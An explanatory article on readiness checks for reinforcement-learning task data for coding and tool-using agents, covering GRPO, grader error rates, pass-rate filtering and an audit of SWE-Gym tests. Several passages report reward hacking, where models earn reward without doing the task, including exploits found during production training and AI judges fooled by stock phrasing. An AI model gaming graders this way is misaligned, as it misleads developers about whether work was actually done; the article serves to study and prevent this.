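# When agent traces are ready for reinforcement learning: task data, flawed graders and adversarial holdouts

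## How agent traces become training data, and what a readiness gate checks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It calls tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, and uses each result to choose the next step. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No human has to demonstrate the right steps, but the model learns whatever behaviour the grader rewards, including behaviour the developer never meant to reward.

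Mistakes at this stage are also expensive. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at firms that build training tasks. They heard that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing cost per task during training, so a bad task can waste more than its purchase price. One interviewee said the basic requirement is that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

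### From instruction to reward

A task consists of an instruction, an environment in which the agent works, and a grader for the result. One typical task, from SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 coding tasks, involves pandas, a widely used Python library for tables of data. The pandas function `read_json` accepted JSON data typed in directly as text. A user filed an issue (a written request to the maintainers) asking them to deprecate this, which means making the function warn users that support will end and point them to an alternative.

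The issue serves as the agent's instruction. The environment is a copy of the pandas code from before the fix, in an isolated container. The grader is a set of tests from the maintainers' fix, and the agent never sees them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used this task and several hundred others to train a nine-billion-parameter model, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. In each attempt, the model searches the code, edits it, perhaps runs it, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the files.

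A trace, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls, results and final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state in which the agent leaves the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Graders for coding tasks usually check the outcome. In SWE-Gym, the grader applies the patch, then runs the tests that failed on the old code and must now pass, along with those that passed before and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a nearly finished patch gets the same reward as an empty one.

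### From reward to weight update

A single reward of 1 or 0 gives no idea whether the attempt was good by the model's own standards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, solves this by comparing several attempts at the same task. The policy, which is the model under training seen as a rule for choosing actions, makes a group of attempts. Each then receives an advantage:

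A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used groups of 16 attempts per question, and Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, which here gives the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A positive advantage raises the probability of what the model wrote in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Every token, or word fragment, that the model produced in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a useless or dishonest step in a passing trace as much as the step that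 fixed the bug. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, which is why developers set pass-rate thresholds for their tasks.

Several teams have changed the formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the division by the standard deviation, which rescales the two values to +0.75 and −0.25 without changing their signs. Zhang and colleagues trained with that variant.

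The formula does not account for whether a solution is right. In another pandas task, Zhang and colleagues found a patch that passed every original test even though it ignored the `into=` argument and so broke existing behaviour. The untrained model passed that task with six different patches, five of which were wrong. If one of the two passes in the group of eight were such a wrong patch, it would earn +1.73, the same as the correct patch.

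The `read_json` task had the opposite problem. Its issue doesn't specify the warning's text, but a hidden test requires the maintainers' exact wording. In one group that Zhang and colleagues examined, all eight attempts added a warning. Two used the maintainers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only the wording test. Under the standard formula, those four receive −0.58. If the grader had accepted them, six attempts would have passed and the four would have received +0.58. The update pushed the model towards guessing the maintainers' sentence and away from other reasonable ways of doing what the issue asked.

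### Fresh attempts and accepted traces

Reinforcement learning uses each trace roughly once. The policy makes new attempts, the grader scores them, training updates the weights, and the updated model makes the next attempts. In a simpler method, developers let a model attempt many tasks, discard the traces that the grader rejects, and train a model to imitate the rest. This is supervised training on synthetic (model-generated) data, and it does not compare attempts within a group.

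Many projects combine supervised training on selected traces with reinforcement learning. *SWE-Master* (2026) first trained a coding agent on about 60,000 selected examples, then ran GRPO with four attempts per task. The second stage raised the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, from 57.8% to 61.4%. DeepSeek-R1's pipeline likewise includes supervised training on filtered model outputs between two stages of reinforcement learning. According to Barber and Denain, supervised training is more practical when good traces are easy to get but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is not.

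A flawed grader damages both imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the grader's errors are in a fixed set of accepted traces, which someone can inspect before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new behaviour as it is trained to score higher, so it may find an exploit, a way of earning the reward without doing the task, that appears in none of the recorded traces. Using such exploits is called reward hacking, and models have learned to do it in production training at Cursor, which makes a code editor, and at Anthropic. A clean set of recorded traces is therefore weaker evidence of readiness for reinforcement learning than for imitation.

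### How often a reward is wrong

A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, like the patch that ignored `into=`. A false negative is a correct solution that the grader rejects, like a sound deprecation with its own wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the false positive rate as the probability that a wrong solution receives reward 1, and the false negative rate as the probability that a correct solution receives reward 0.

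A low false positive rate can still leave most rewards wrong. Training reinforces accepted attempts, so the number that matters is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, and this depends on how often the model truly succeeds. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the formula for a grader that accepts every correct solution. With true success rate α and false positive rate ε, the wrong share is

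(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks it solves 10% of the time, the grader rewards 100 correct solutions and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 45 of the 145 rewards, or 31%, go to wrong solutions. If the model solves the tasks only 2% of the time, the grader rewards 20 correct solutions and 49 wrong ones, and the share of rewards going to wrong solutions rises to 71%.

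| True success rate | Correct solutions accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of rewards that are wrong | False positive rate that would hold this share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 71% | 0.2% |

In practice, hard tasks need much stricter graders than easy ones, as the last column shows. The developer gets little warning from the pass rate, because the grader's errors inflate it. In the example, true success falls by a factor of five, from 10% to 2%, but the observed pass rate only about halves, from 14.5% to 6.9%.

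Rao and colleagues checked the pattern on mathematics problems. Human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% of these answers wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. For the last group, two AI judges marked only 24% and 13% of the answers wrong, so a second model is not a safe substitute for the experts.

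In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that false positives made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty, without the steep climb shown in the table. The table assumes a fixed false positive rate, but their result suggests that wrong patches on these tasks pass less often when the task is hard. The calculation is best read as a warning about the effect of a fixed error rate, and an actual collection needs its own measurement.

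There is also some direct evidence that stricter tests improve training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes two training runs on the same 4,889 coding tasks, one with the original tests and one with strengthened tests. The model trained with strengthened tests scored higher at every matched step, and its score of 59.1 at step 200 was higher than any the other run reached by step 350. Zhang and colleagues point out that these were single runs, and their own smaller set of added tests made no detectable difference to held-out scores.

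The formula treats errors as random. Random errors are comparatively harmless because a correct solution still earns more on average than a wrong one, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. But Cai and colleagues warn that real errors depend on content. They cite findings that AI judges accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. An average error rate measured on typical attempts would not reveal this, and a policy that began using the phrase would often be rewarded for wrong answers.

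### Why an ordinary holdout is not enough

Machine learning developers usually check their results with a holdout, which is material they keep out of both training and the design of the grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is winding down, calls for a training set and a separate test set. Because the same grader scores both, the test set can show whether the model has merely memorised its training tasks, but not whether the grader is right.

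Suppose Model A solves 40% of the held-out tasks and the grader accepts 5% of its wrong solutions, for a score of 43%. Model B solves only 38%, but it has learned in training to get 15% of its wrong solutions accepted, so it scores 47% and ranks above the better model. Zhang and colleagues' study had this limitation. They graded held-out attempts with the benchmarks' original tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could not show whether a model wrote fewer wrong patches that pass.

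To avoid relying on the grader to check itself, the developer needs cases whose right verdict is already known. The crudest check uses two fixed answers. *TRON* (2026), on training for visual reasoning, describes "quality gates" in which a known correct answer must score 1 and a fixed wrong answer must score 0. Coding collections similarly confirm that the reference fix, the known correct solution shipped with the task, passes the tests and that the original code fails them. Both pandas tasks had passed that check, but it covers only one right solution and one wrong one, and the problems arose with other solutions.

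An adversarial holdout is a set of attempted exploits, plausible wrong solutions and traps built to expose flaws in the grader, whereas an ordinary holdout samples typical cases. If the grader accepts one of the wrong solutions, it has a flaw, regardless of its average score. The cases have to stay hidden from whoever repairs the grader. If an engineer has patched the grader against a list of exploits, rerunning that list only confirms that the patches work and gives little evidence about exploits that weren't on it.

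### The readiness gate

A readiness gate is a set of checks that task data and graders must pass before training on them begins. No standard procedure of that name exists, and the term is only a plain label for checks that different teams combine in different ways. They come down to three questions:

- Are there enough usable tasks? A task is usable if the agent can run it and solve it, and if the present model neither always fails nor always passes.
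- Are the rewards correct? This means measuring false positives and false negatives against something other than the grader itself, such as expert review or a program that demonstrates the fault in an accepted patch.
- Does the grader withstand attack? Here the evidence comes from an adversary that tries to earn the reward without doing the work.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a process close to such a gate. Before training, the team cleaned the environments over several rounds while an agent searched for exploits. They kept auditing traces during the run, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that the screening missed, and they set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of traces, though this counts only the hacks they detected.

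*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows more clearly how much a gate can miss. Its developers also audited their environments before launch, yet they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. One public collection had been returning the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and SWE-Gym had left the maintainers' fix readable in the code's history.

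## How many tasks, and how hard: entry conditions for reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI has published conditions for deciding whether a developer's tasks are enough to start training. The conditions are for customers of its reinforcement fine-tuning service, who supply the tasks and a grader. OpenAI then runs reinforcement learning on one of its own models, o4-mini.

As part of the wind-down, OpenAI closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, a tool for testing models, to shut down on 30 November 2026. The conditions are still useful because most of them follow from how this kind of training works rather than from one company's product.

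### OpenAI's conditions and the reasons for them

The first condition is that experts agree. According to OpenAI, qualified people working independently with only the instructions and information the model gets should reach the same answer. If they don't, the grader has to reward one expert's answer over the others, and training pushes the model towards that person's preferences. The `read_json` task would fail this check because its hidden test requires the maintainers' exact wording.

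Customers should also run the model on their tasks before training, because a model that scores at the very top of the scale has nothing to improve, and one that scores at the very bottom has no successes to reinforce.

The developer needs a pass rate for each task, because an average score can hide a lack of training signal. A model that always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60 scores 40%, but it would learn nothing from any of them under GRPO because all attempts at the same task would receive the same reward.

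Tasks should also be guess-proof. When a model guesses right, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess, however poor. OpenAI suggests splitting broad answer classes into narrower ones, or replacing multiple choice with open answers. Its own worked example uses a security questionnaire with the answers "yes", "no" or "needs review", so a blind guess would be right about a third of the time. But the model must also explain its answer, and a second model's score for the explanation makes up half the reward.

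OpenAI recommends a trial with several dozen to a few hundred examples to find out whether the method helps before paying for a large dataset. This range is practical advice for a first test, not a measured minimum for a finished agent. Dozens can be enough if their quality is high. More good data allows a larger batch (the number of examples behind each weight update), which tends to make training steadier. The service accepts up to 50,000 training examples.

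### What practitioners aim for

"Some success" is vague. Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A founder of a firm that builds training environments explained that a task with no successes may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

A developer might also discard a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time. One interviewee recommended a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks that start at 0% can become learnable as the model improves. These figures reflect working habits in a secretive industry, and the interviews don't include experiments comparing thresholds.

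At the rates the interviewees reported, 300 tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000 to buy. In rare cases, a complex software task costs as much as $20,000. Mechanize, a startup that builds such tasks, estimates computing costs of $2,400 per task, which would add $720,000 for 300 tasks. That estimate presumably reflects training at a large lab, and training a small model would cost much less.

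Environments can be a separate expense. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a website replica and about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, so a developer who has paid for one has a strong incentive to write many similar tasks for the same software.

### The chance that a group carries any signal

A short calculation shows why very low pass rates are a problem. Suppose the model passes a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. In a group of G attempts, the chance that all pass is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. Only a mixed group carries a signal, and the chance of one is therefore

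1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With p = 2% and G = 8, p^G is negligible and (1 − p)^G is 0.98^8, or about 0.85. Only about 15% of groups carry a signal, and the model's attempts in the other 85% are wasted. With G = 64, the share of groups with a signal rises to 73%.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
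| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a pass rate of 2%, the model needs 50 attempts per success on average, regardless of group size. A larger group does make it more likely that a given task contributes to training each time it comes up.

The table also shows that groups of eight carry a signal 94% of the time at a 70% pass rate, as often as at 30%. A shortage of signal therefore can't explain why developers retire tasks near 70%. A more likely reason is that the model has little left to gain on such tasks and would learn more if the same computing time were spent on others.

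A signal in this sense only means that the rewards within a group differ, and they can differ for bad reasons. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question passes 25% of the time, so 90% of its groups of eight carry a signal although it knows nothing about the subject. Wrong tests can also give a task a pass rate that looks suitable for training, and filtering by pass rate will not detect them.

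### What agent studies needed

The largest cut in the studies here comes from coding. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with SWE-rebench, a public collection of 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects. They kept 7,249, about a third, after applying four filters:

- They removed tasks whose tests failed on invalid names or imports, because an agent could pass only by guessing what the maintainers had called something.
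- They kept only tasks that change at most seven files and fewer than 500 lines.
- They dropped tasks that a language model had marked down for an unclear issue, excessive complexity or flawed tests.
- They ran the tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results, which came mostly from calls to external services and from rounding errors.

None of these filters uses the trained model's pass rate. The 72-billion-parameter starting model solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands. The team let it attempt each selected task ten times and trained it on the 6,548 traces that passed, which raised the score to 20%. Reinforcement learning on all 7,249 tasks, again with ten attempts each, then raised the score to 35.7%.

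They filtered by difficulty only at this point. They dropped every task that the model had never solved during training and those it solved about two thirds of the time, which left 2,028 tasks. A second stage of training on these brought the score to 39.0%. The filter may not explain the gain, since the team also doubled the number of steps allowed per attempt, the length of text the model could handle and the batch size. On newer SWE-rebench tasks, the second stage made no clear difference. The score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on tasks from May and from 31.2% to 31.7% on tasks from June.

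Other projects also needed supervised training on selected traces to get the first successes. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a data-analysis agent that must record how each claim follows from the raw data. Ordinary models couldn't produce such records, so rewards would have been too rare to learn from. The team therefore began with about 36,000 supervised examples from a stronger model.

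For tool use, the numbers are much smaller. Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, trained small models to answer requests using tools such as maps, search and financial data from 28 servers. They found the 104 tasks of an existing benchmark "insufficient for stable reinforcement finetuning", so they generated more than 1,000 new ones and filtered them by a model's ratings of solvability and usefulness. They then had Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, attempt the remaining tasks, and kept the 304 on which it scored reasonably well (at least 4 out of 10 according to the main text, above 5 according to an appendix). After training on these, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 2.73 to 3.87 out of 10 on the original 104.

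The comparison doesn't show that the threshold lies between 104 and 304 tasks, because the new set was both larger and better, and it can't separate the effects of size and quality. Gupta and colleagues also reported that even strong agents did badly on many of the original tasks, which made the rewards noisy, and their filters addressed that problem.

Their screening also tests something different from OpenAI's. Kimi K2's success shows that a task is possible, but a model a tiny fraction of its size might still never solve it. Partial credit reduced this problem. A judge model scored each attempt on a list of criteria, so two attempts rarely received the same reward. The signal formula doesn't apply to these scores because it assumes rewards of 1 or 0. The developer instead has to check whether small differences in score reflect better work or an inconsistent judge.

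### Pass-rate bands and the attempts behind them

In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) used explicit pass-rate ranges to select problems for a reasoning model that is not primarily an agent. They ran the model five times on each problem just before reinforcement learning. They kept mathematics problems with a pass rate above 0 and up to 80%, or one to four successes. For instruction following, the ceiling was 40%, or two successes. For code, they first used published pass rates to remove problems with no successes or more than ten in 16 attempts, then ran their own model on the rest.

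| Source | Basis for the measurement | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees of Barber and Denain | 64 or 128 attempts | At least one success; retired near 70% |
| Golubev and colleagues, second stage | All attempts in earlier training | Solved at least once, but less than about two thirds of the time |
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | 5 attempts | 1 to 4 successes |
| Lee and colleagues, instruction following | 5 attempts | 1 or 2 successes |
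| Gupta and colleagues | A much larger model's score | At least 4 (or above 5) out of 10 |

The bands look similar, but the number of attempts behind them matters a lot for hard tasks. A filter that discards a task as unsolvable after five failed attempts will throw out 59% of tasks with a true pass rate of 10%, and 90% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%. For the 2% tasks, the loss falls to 27% with 64 attempts and about 8% with 128, which is probably why the interviewees named those numbers.

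Screening 300 tasks takes 1,500 attempts at five per task and 19,200 at 64 per task. A reasonable compromise is to screen every task with a few attempts, then make more attempts only on tasks with no success. A developer who can't run the extra attempts should at least set the unsolved tasks aside and try them again later, since some of them are the hard tasks the developer will need as the model improves.

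### A web agent that gained nothing

A suitable pass rate still doesn't guarantee that training will help. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used MiniWoB, a benchmark of small web-page tasks such as clicking, typing and selecting. After supervised training, a four-billion-parameter model solved 49.1% of 55 test episodes across 11 tasks. They then ran GRPO 18 times with different learning rates, random seeds and other settings.

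No run gave a credible improvement. The best scored 3.6 points higher (two more episodes out of 55), with a confidence interval from 0 to about 11 points. Higher learning rates lowered the score, to 33.3% in one setting and zero in another. There was still no credible improvement with more test episodes, larger groups, screenshots in place of text, or a model twice the size.

Overly easy tasks don't explain this result. On tasks that the supervised model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which would qualify under most of the bands above, the best run increased successes only from 13 to 15 out of 35 episodes.

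Gan and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in how the model chose tokens in testing and in training. They tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. In training, the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, because GRPO needs varied attempts. On these 11 tasks, the sampled attempts succeeded only 32% to 38% of the time, against 49% for greedy decoding, so the model was learning from worse attempts than it produced with greedy decoding.

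To check this, they looked through all 119 MiniWoB tasks and picked ten on which random attempts succeeded more often than greedy ones. On one of these, drawing a line, random attempts succeeded more than half the time and greedy ones never did. On the ten tasks, the same training recipe raised the score from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points with an interval from 8 to 40. Five of six runs improved by at least 12 points.

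This suggests that developers can run a quick extra check before training by measuring success with both greedy decoding and random sampling. If the random attempts do no better, training will probably bring little gain. But the evidence covers one benchmark and one family of small models, and the rule depends partly on how the team scored the results. If the team had also tested with random attempts, training might have shown a gain on the first 11 tasks just by making the model's random behaviour more like its greedy behaviour. The check is most relevant to developers who will deploy the agent with greedy decoding.

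### What a task count can and cannot show

A task count is of little use without pass rates. With groups of eight attempts per task, 300 tasks at a 2% pass rate yield about 45 groups with a training signal per epoch. A hundred tasks at 30% yield about 94, with a third as many attempts.

The number of tasks does limit what a trial can measure. With 55 test episodes, Gan and colleagues could not rule out a gain of several points from their best run, while 50 episodes were enough to confirm a gain of 22 points. A developer can therefore use a trial with several dozen tasks to find out whether training helps a great deal, as OpenAI proposed, but not to distinguish a gain of three or four points from noise.

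It also helps to work out the starting number of tasks from the number needed at the end of training. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 tasks and had 2,028 in their second stage, fewer than one in ten. Gupta and colleagues kept fewer than one in three. A developer who expects to need 300 usable tasks should plan to collect or generate at least 1,000, and several times that if the run is long enough for the easier tasks to become too easy for the model.

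Spread of difficulty is a separate condition, because task sets with the same average pass rate can behave very differently. If every task starts with a 30% pass rate, most may become too easy at about the same time, and training stalls for lack of material. In a set that ranges from almost never solved to often solved, harder tasks become useful as the easier ones drop out. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees called this "a smooth gradient".

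Pass rates don't measure how diverse the tasks are. Combinatorics made up half of the mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues started with, so they sampled equally from four areas. They also found that training on instruction following alone tended to make the model worse at mathematics and code, so they trained on all three together to limit this. Tasks can also be too different from each other. Another of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next.

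The best test of task diversity is performance outside the training environments. Gupta and colleagues built 100 tasks using 11 servers that the model had never seen. The four-billion-parameter model's score on them rose from 3.16 to 4.12 out of 10, nearly as large a gain as on the familiar servers. The 304 training tasks, spread over 28 servers, were therefore varied enough to teach something general about using tools.

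## SWE-Gym: tasks that look hard because their tests are wrong

A model can fail every attempt at a task because the task is too hard or because the tests reject correct solutions. Developers usually assume the task is too hard. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym to measure how often its tests reject correct solutions, then trained a model on original and audited tasks to see whether the difference affects training. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejects at least one correct fix.

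### How the audit worked

The audit began with 2,265 usable tasks. A first screening removed those whose reference fix failed, whose tests gave inconsistent results or needed the network, or whose issue was empty or misleading.

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then looked for false negatives:

1. Each model read every assertion (a check of one condition) in the tests that a fix must make pass, and judged whether a correct fix could fail it. The models saw the reference fix and the surrounding code, but not the task's pass rate.
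2. If either model flagged an assertion, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the disputed detail.
3. They ran the tests on these alternatives. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's fix and the two debated. This cleared 171 tasks.

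The result was 1,091 flawed tasks. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128.

One disputed task comes from MONAI, a library for medical imaging. The issue reports that a function mishandles NumPy arrays with no dimensions, and it uses a plain integer to illustrate the cause. The hidden test also passes a plain integer to the function. One model classified a fix for arrays alone as sufficient, while the other classified it as incomplete because it didn't cover integers. Running the tests can show that they reject a patch, but someone still has to judge whether the patch should have passed.

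Where possible, Zhang and colleagues repaired a flawed task by adding the missing requirement to the issue. One task came from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise an error. The test also checks that the error message reads "No policy is associated with the given resource." The untrained model failed all eight attempts. After one sentence giving the message was added to the issue, the model succeeded in seven.

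On the repaired tasks, the model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight tries, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same when measured again. This is good evidence that missing information had been the obstacle, at least on tasks that could be repaired. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed all the checks, which included a search for hints that revealed the solution. The team removed the remaining flawed tasks and released 1,087 tasks as SWE-Gym-Verified.

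To check for false positives, they collected 1,854 different passing patches that the untrained model had written for audited tasks. The two models labelled each patch without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it wrong and a counterexample confirmed it. A counterexample is a short program that gives the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different one on the patch, which shows that the patch broke something that already worked.

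By this standard, 484 patches, or 26%, were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because a counterexample of this kind can't expose an incomplete fix. Both models judged another 172 patches wrong without producing a working counterexample.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that the issue left the tested detail unspecified for all 8 flagged assertions from never-solved tasks, but for only 25 of 37 from tasks that the model sometimes solved. The audit is therefore less reliable on the sometimes-solved tasks, which matter most for training.

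### Where the errors are

The original training set had 512 tasks. The untrained model failed all eight attempts on 77 of them and passed between one and seven on the other 435. The tests rejected correct fixes on 74% of the tasks the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Including flawed tasks that the team could repair raises these shares to 83% and 28%.

Human labels also show the contrast, without relying on the two models. For *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), people labeled SWE-Gym tasks whose issue did not match the maintainers' code change. They labeled 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved tasks as having tests or patches that go beyond the issue.

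Extra attempts only partly separate hard tasks from broken ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at tasks it had never solved from the pool that the original set came from. Of the tasks it then solved at least once, 34% were flawed, compared with 79% of those it still never solved.

About half of the false negatives involve behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified function names or interfaces, exact strings, and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth.

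Benchmarks used for testing show the same pattern, even after human screening. In SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between the issue and the code change in 41% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, compared with 6% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix with a different function name fails immediately.

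*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) tested the explanation more directly. Two AI judges flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require details the task doesn't state. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved and 5% of those that nearly all of them solved. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these patches passed only because the tests were easier, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model was forced to loosen tests on unflagged tasks. The gap between 61% and 29% still suggests that many of the failed patches were correct.

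False positives, by contrast, are common at every pass rate. More than half of the audited tasks with any passing patch had at least one passing patch that was confirmed to be wrong.

### Errors that train the model and errors that don't

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed rewards, so a flawed task on which every attempt fails has no effect on the weights. Zhang and colleagues traced the flawed tasks through three training runs on the original set. Of 3,840 groups of eight attempts, 2,365 had mixed rewards and so contributed to the weight updates.

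| Flawed tasks in the original set | Number of tasks | Share of all tasks | Groups carrying gradient | Share of all such groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |

Errors in never-solved tasks waste computing time but teach the model very little. A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks, but only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that come from flawed tasks.

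The untrained model passed the `read_json` task in two of eight attempts, so the task would survive under most of the pass-rate bands that developers use. In the six groups for which Zhang and colleagues had detailed test records, 8 of 48 attempts passed and another 15 failed only the test of the warning's wording. When they removed that test, 11 of those 15 passed. A fairer grader would have rewarded at least 19 attempts instead of 8.

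They repeated this on 20 sometimes-solved tasks where they could switch off every flagged assertion. With those assertions off, about 30% of the rejected attempts passed, and 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one such attempt. Some of these attempts may still be wrong, since the remaining tests also accept wrong patches.

The few groups from never-solved tasks that produce a gradient can be especially misleading. In another moto task, the issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but a hidden test requires the same of a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts, 30 failed only the test of the second function. The one attempt that passed was also the only one that changed the second function. Without the division by the standard deviation, that attempt got an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven in its group got −0.125,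 so the update favoured making a change that nobody had requested.

A policy can learn to satisfy an arbitrary requirement if it sometimes does so by chance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a grader rejected every answer written in English and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

The 19.5% figure could be too high or too low. It falls to 12.2% if only verdicts upheld by both models count. But it leaves out the tasks that the team later repaired, whose issues omitted a requirement in the original set.

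### Training on the audited tasks

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set kept SWE-Gym's issues and tests unchanged.
- The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with more sometimes-solved ones, as a pass-rate filter would.
- The audited set came from SWE-Gym-Verified and had nearly the same spread of difficulty as the original set. The two sets shared 314 tasks.
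- The hardened set was the audited set with 493 new tests on 143 tasks, made from the counterexamples.

They trained the model, Qwen3.5-9B, three times on each set, using different random seeds and 80 steps per run. They chose the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each run using 100 development tasks, then tested it on other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks in several programming languages. Neither benchmark shared any code projects with the training tasks.

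| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores on SWE-bench Verified 2.4 points higher than training on the original tasks, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. On Pro, training on the original tasks brought no improvement.

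Averaged over the two benchmarks, the audited runs gained between 2.8 and 5.1 points and the original runs between 0.4 and 2.3, so every audited run beat every original run. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The filtered set did no better than the original on average, but this depends on one run that scored 5.7 points below the untrained model on Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points. The study is therefore inconclusive about whether filtering is better than doing nothing. It gives firmer evidence that auditing is better than filtering, because the audited set stays at least 1.6 points ahead whichever single run is left out.

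Training runs on the original and audited sets scored about the same on the development tasks through step 40. The original set's average peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited set's average finished at 53.0%. A short trial would have missed this gap. The main comparison used each run's best checkpoint, so it left out most of the original set's decline.

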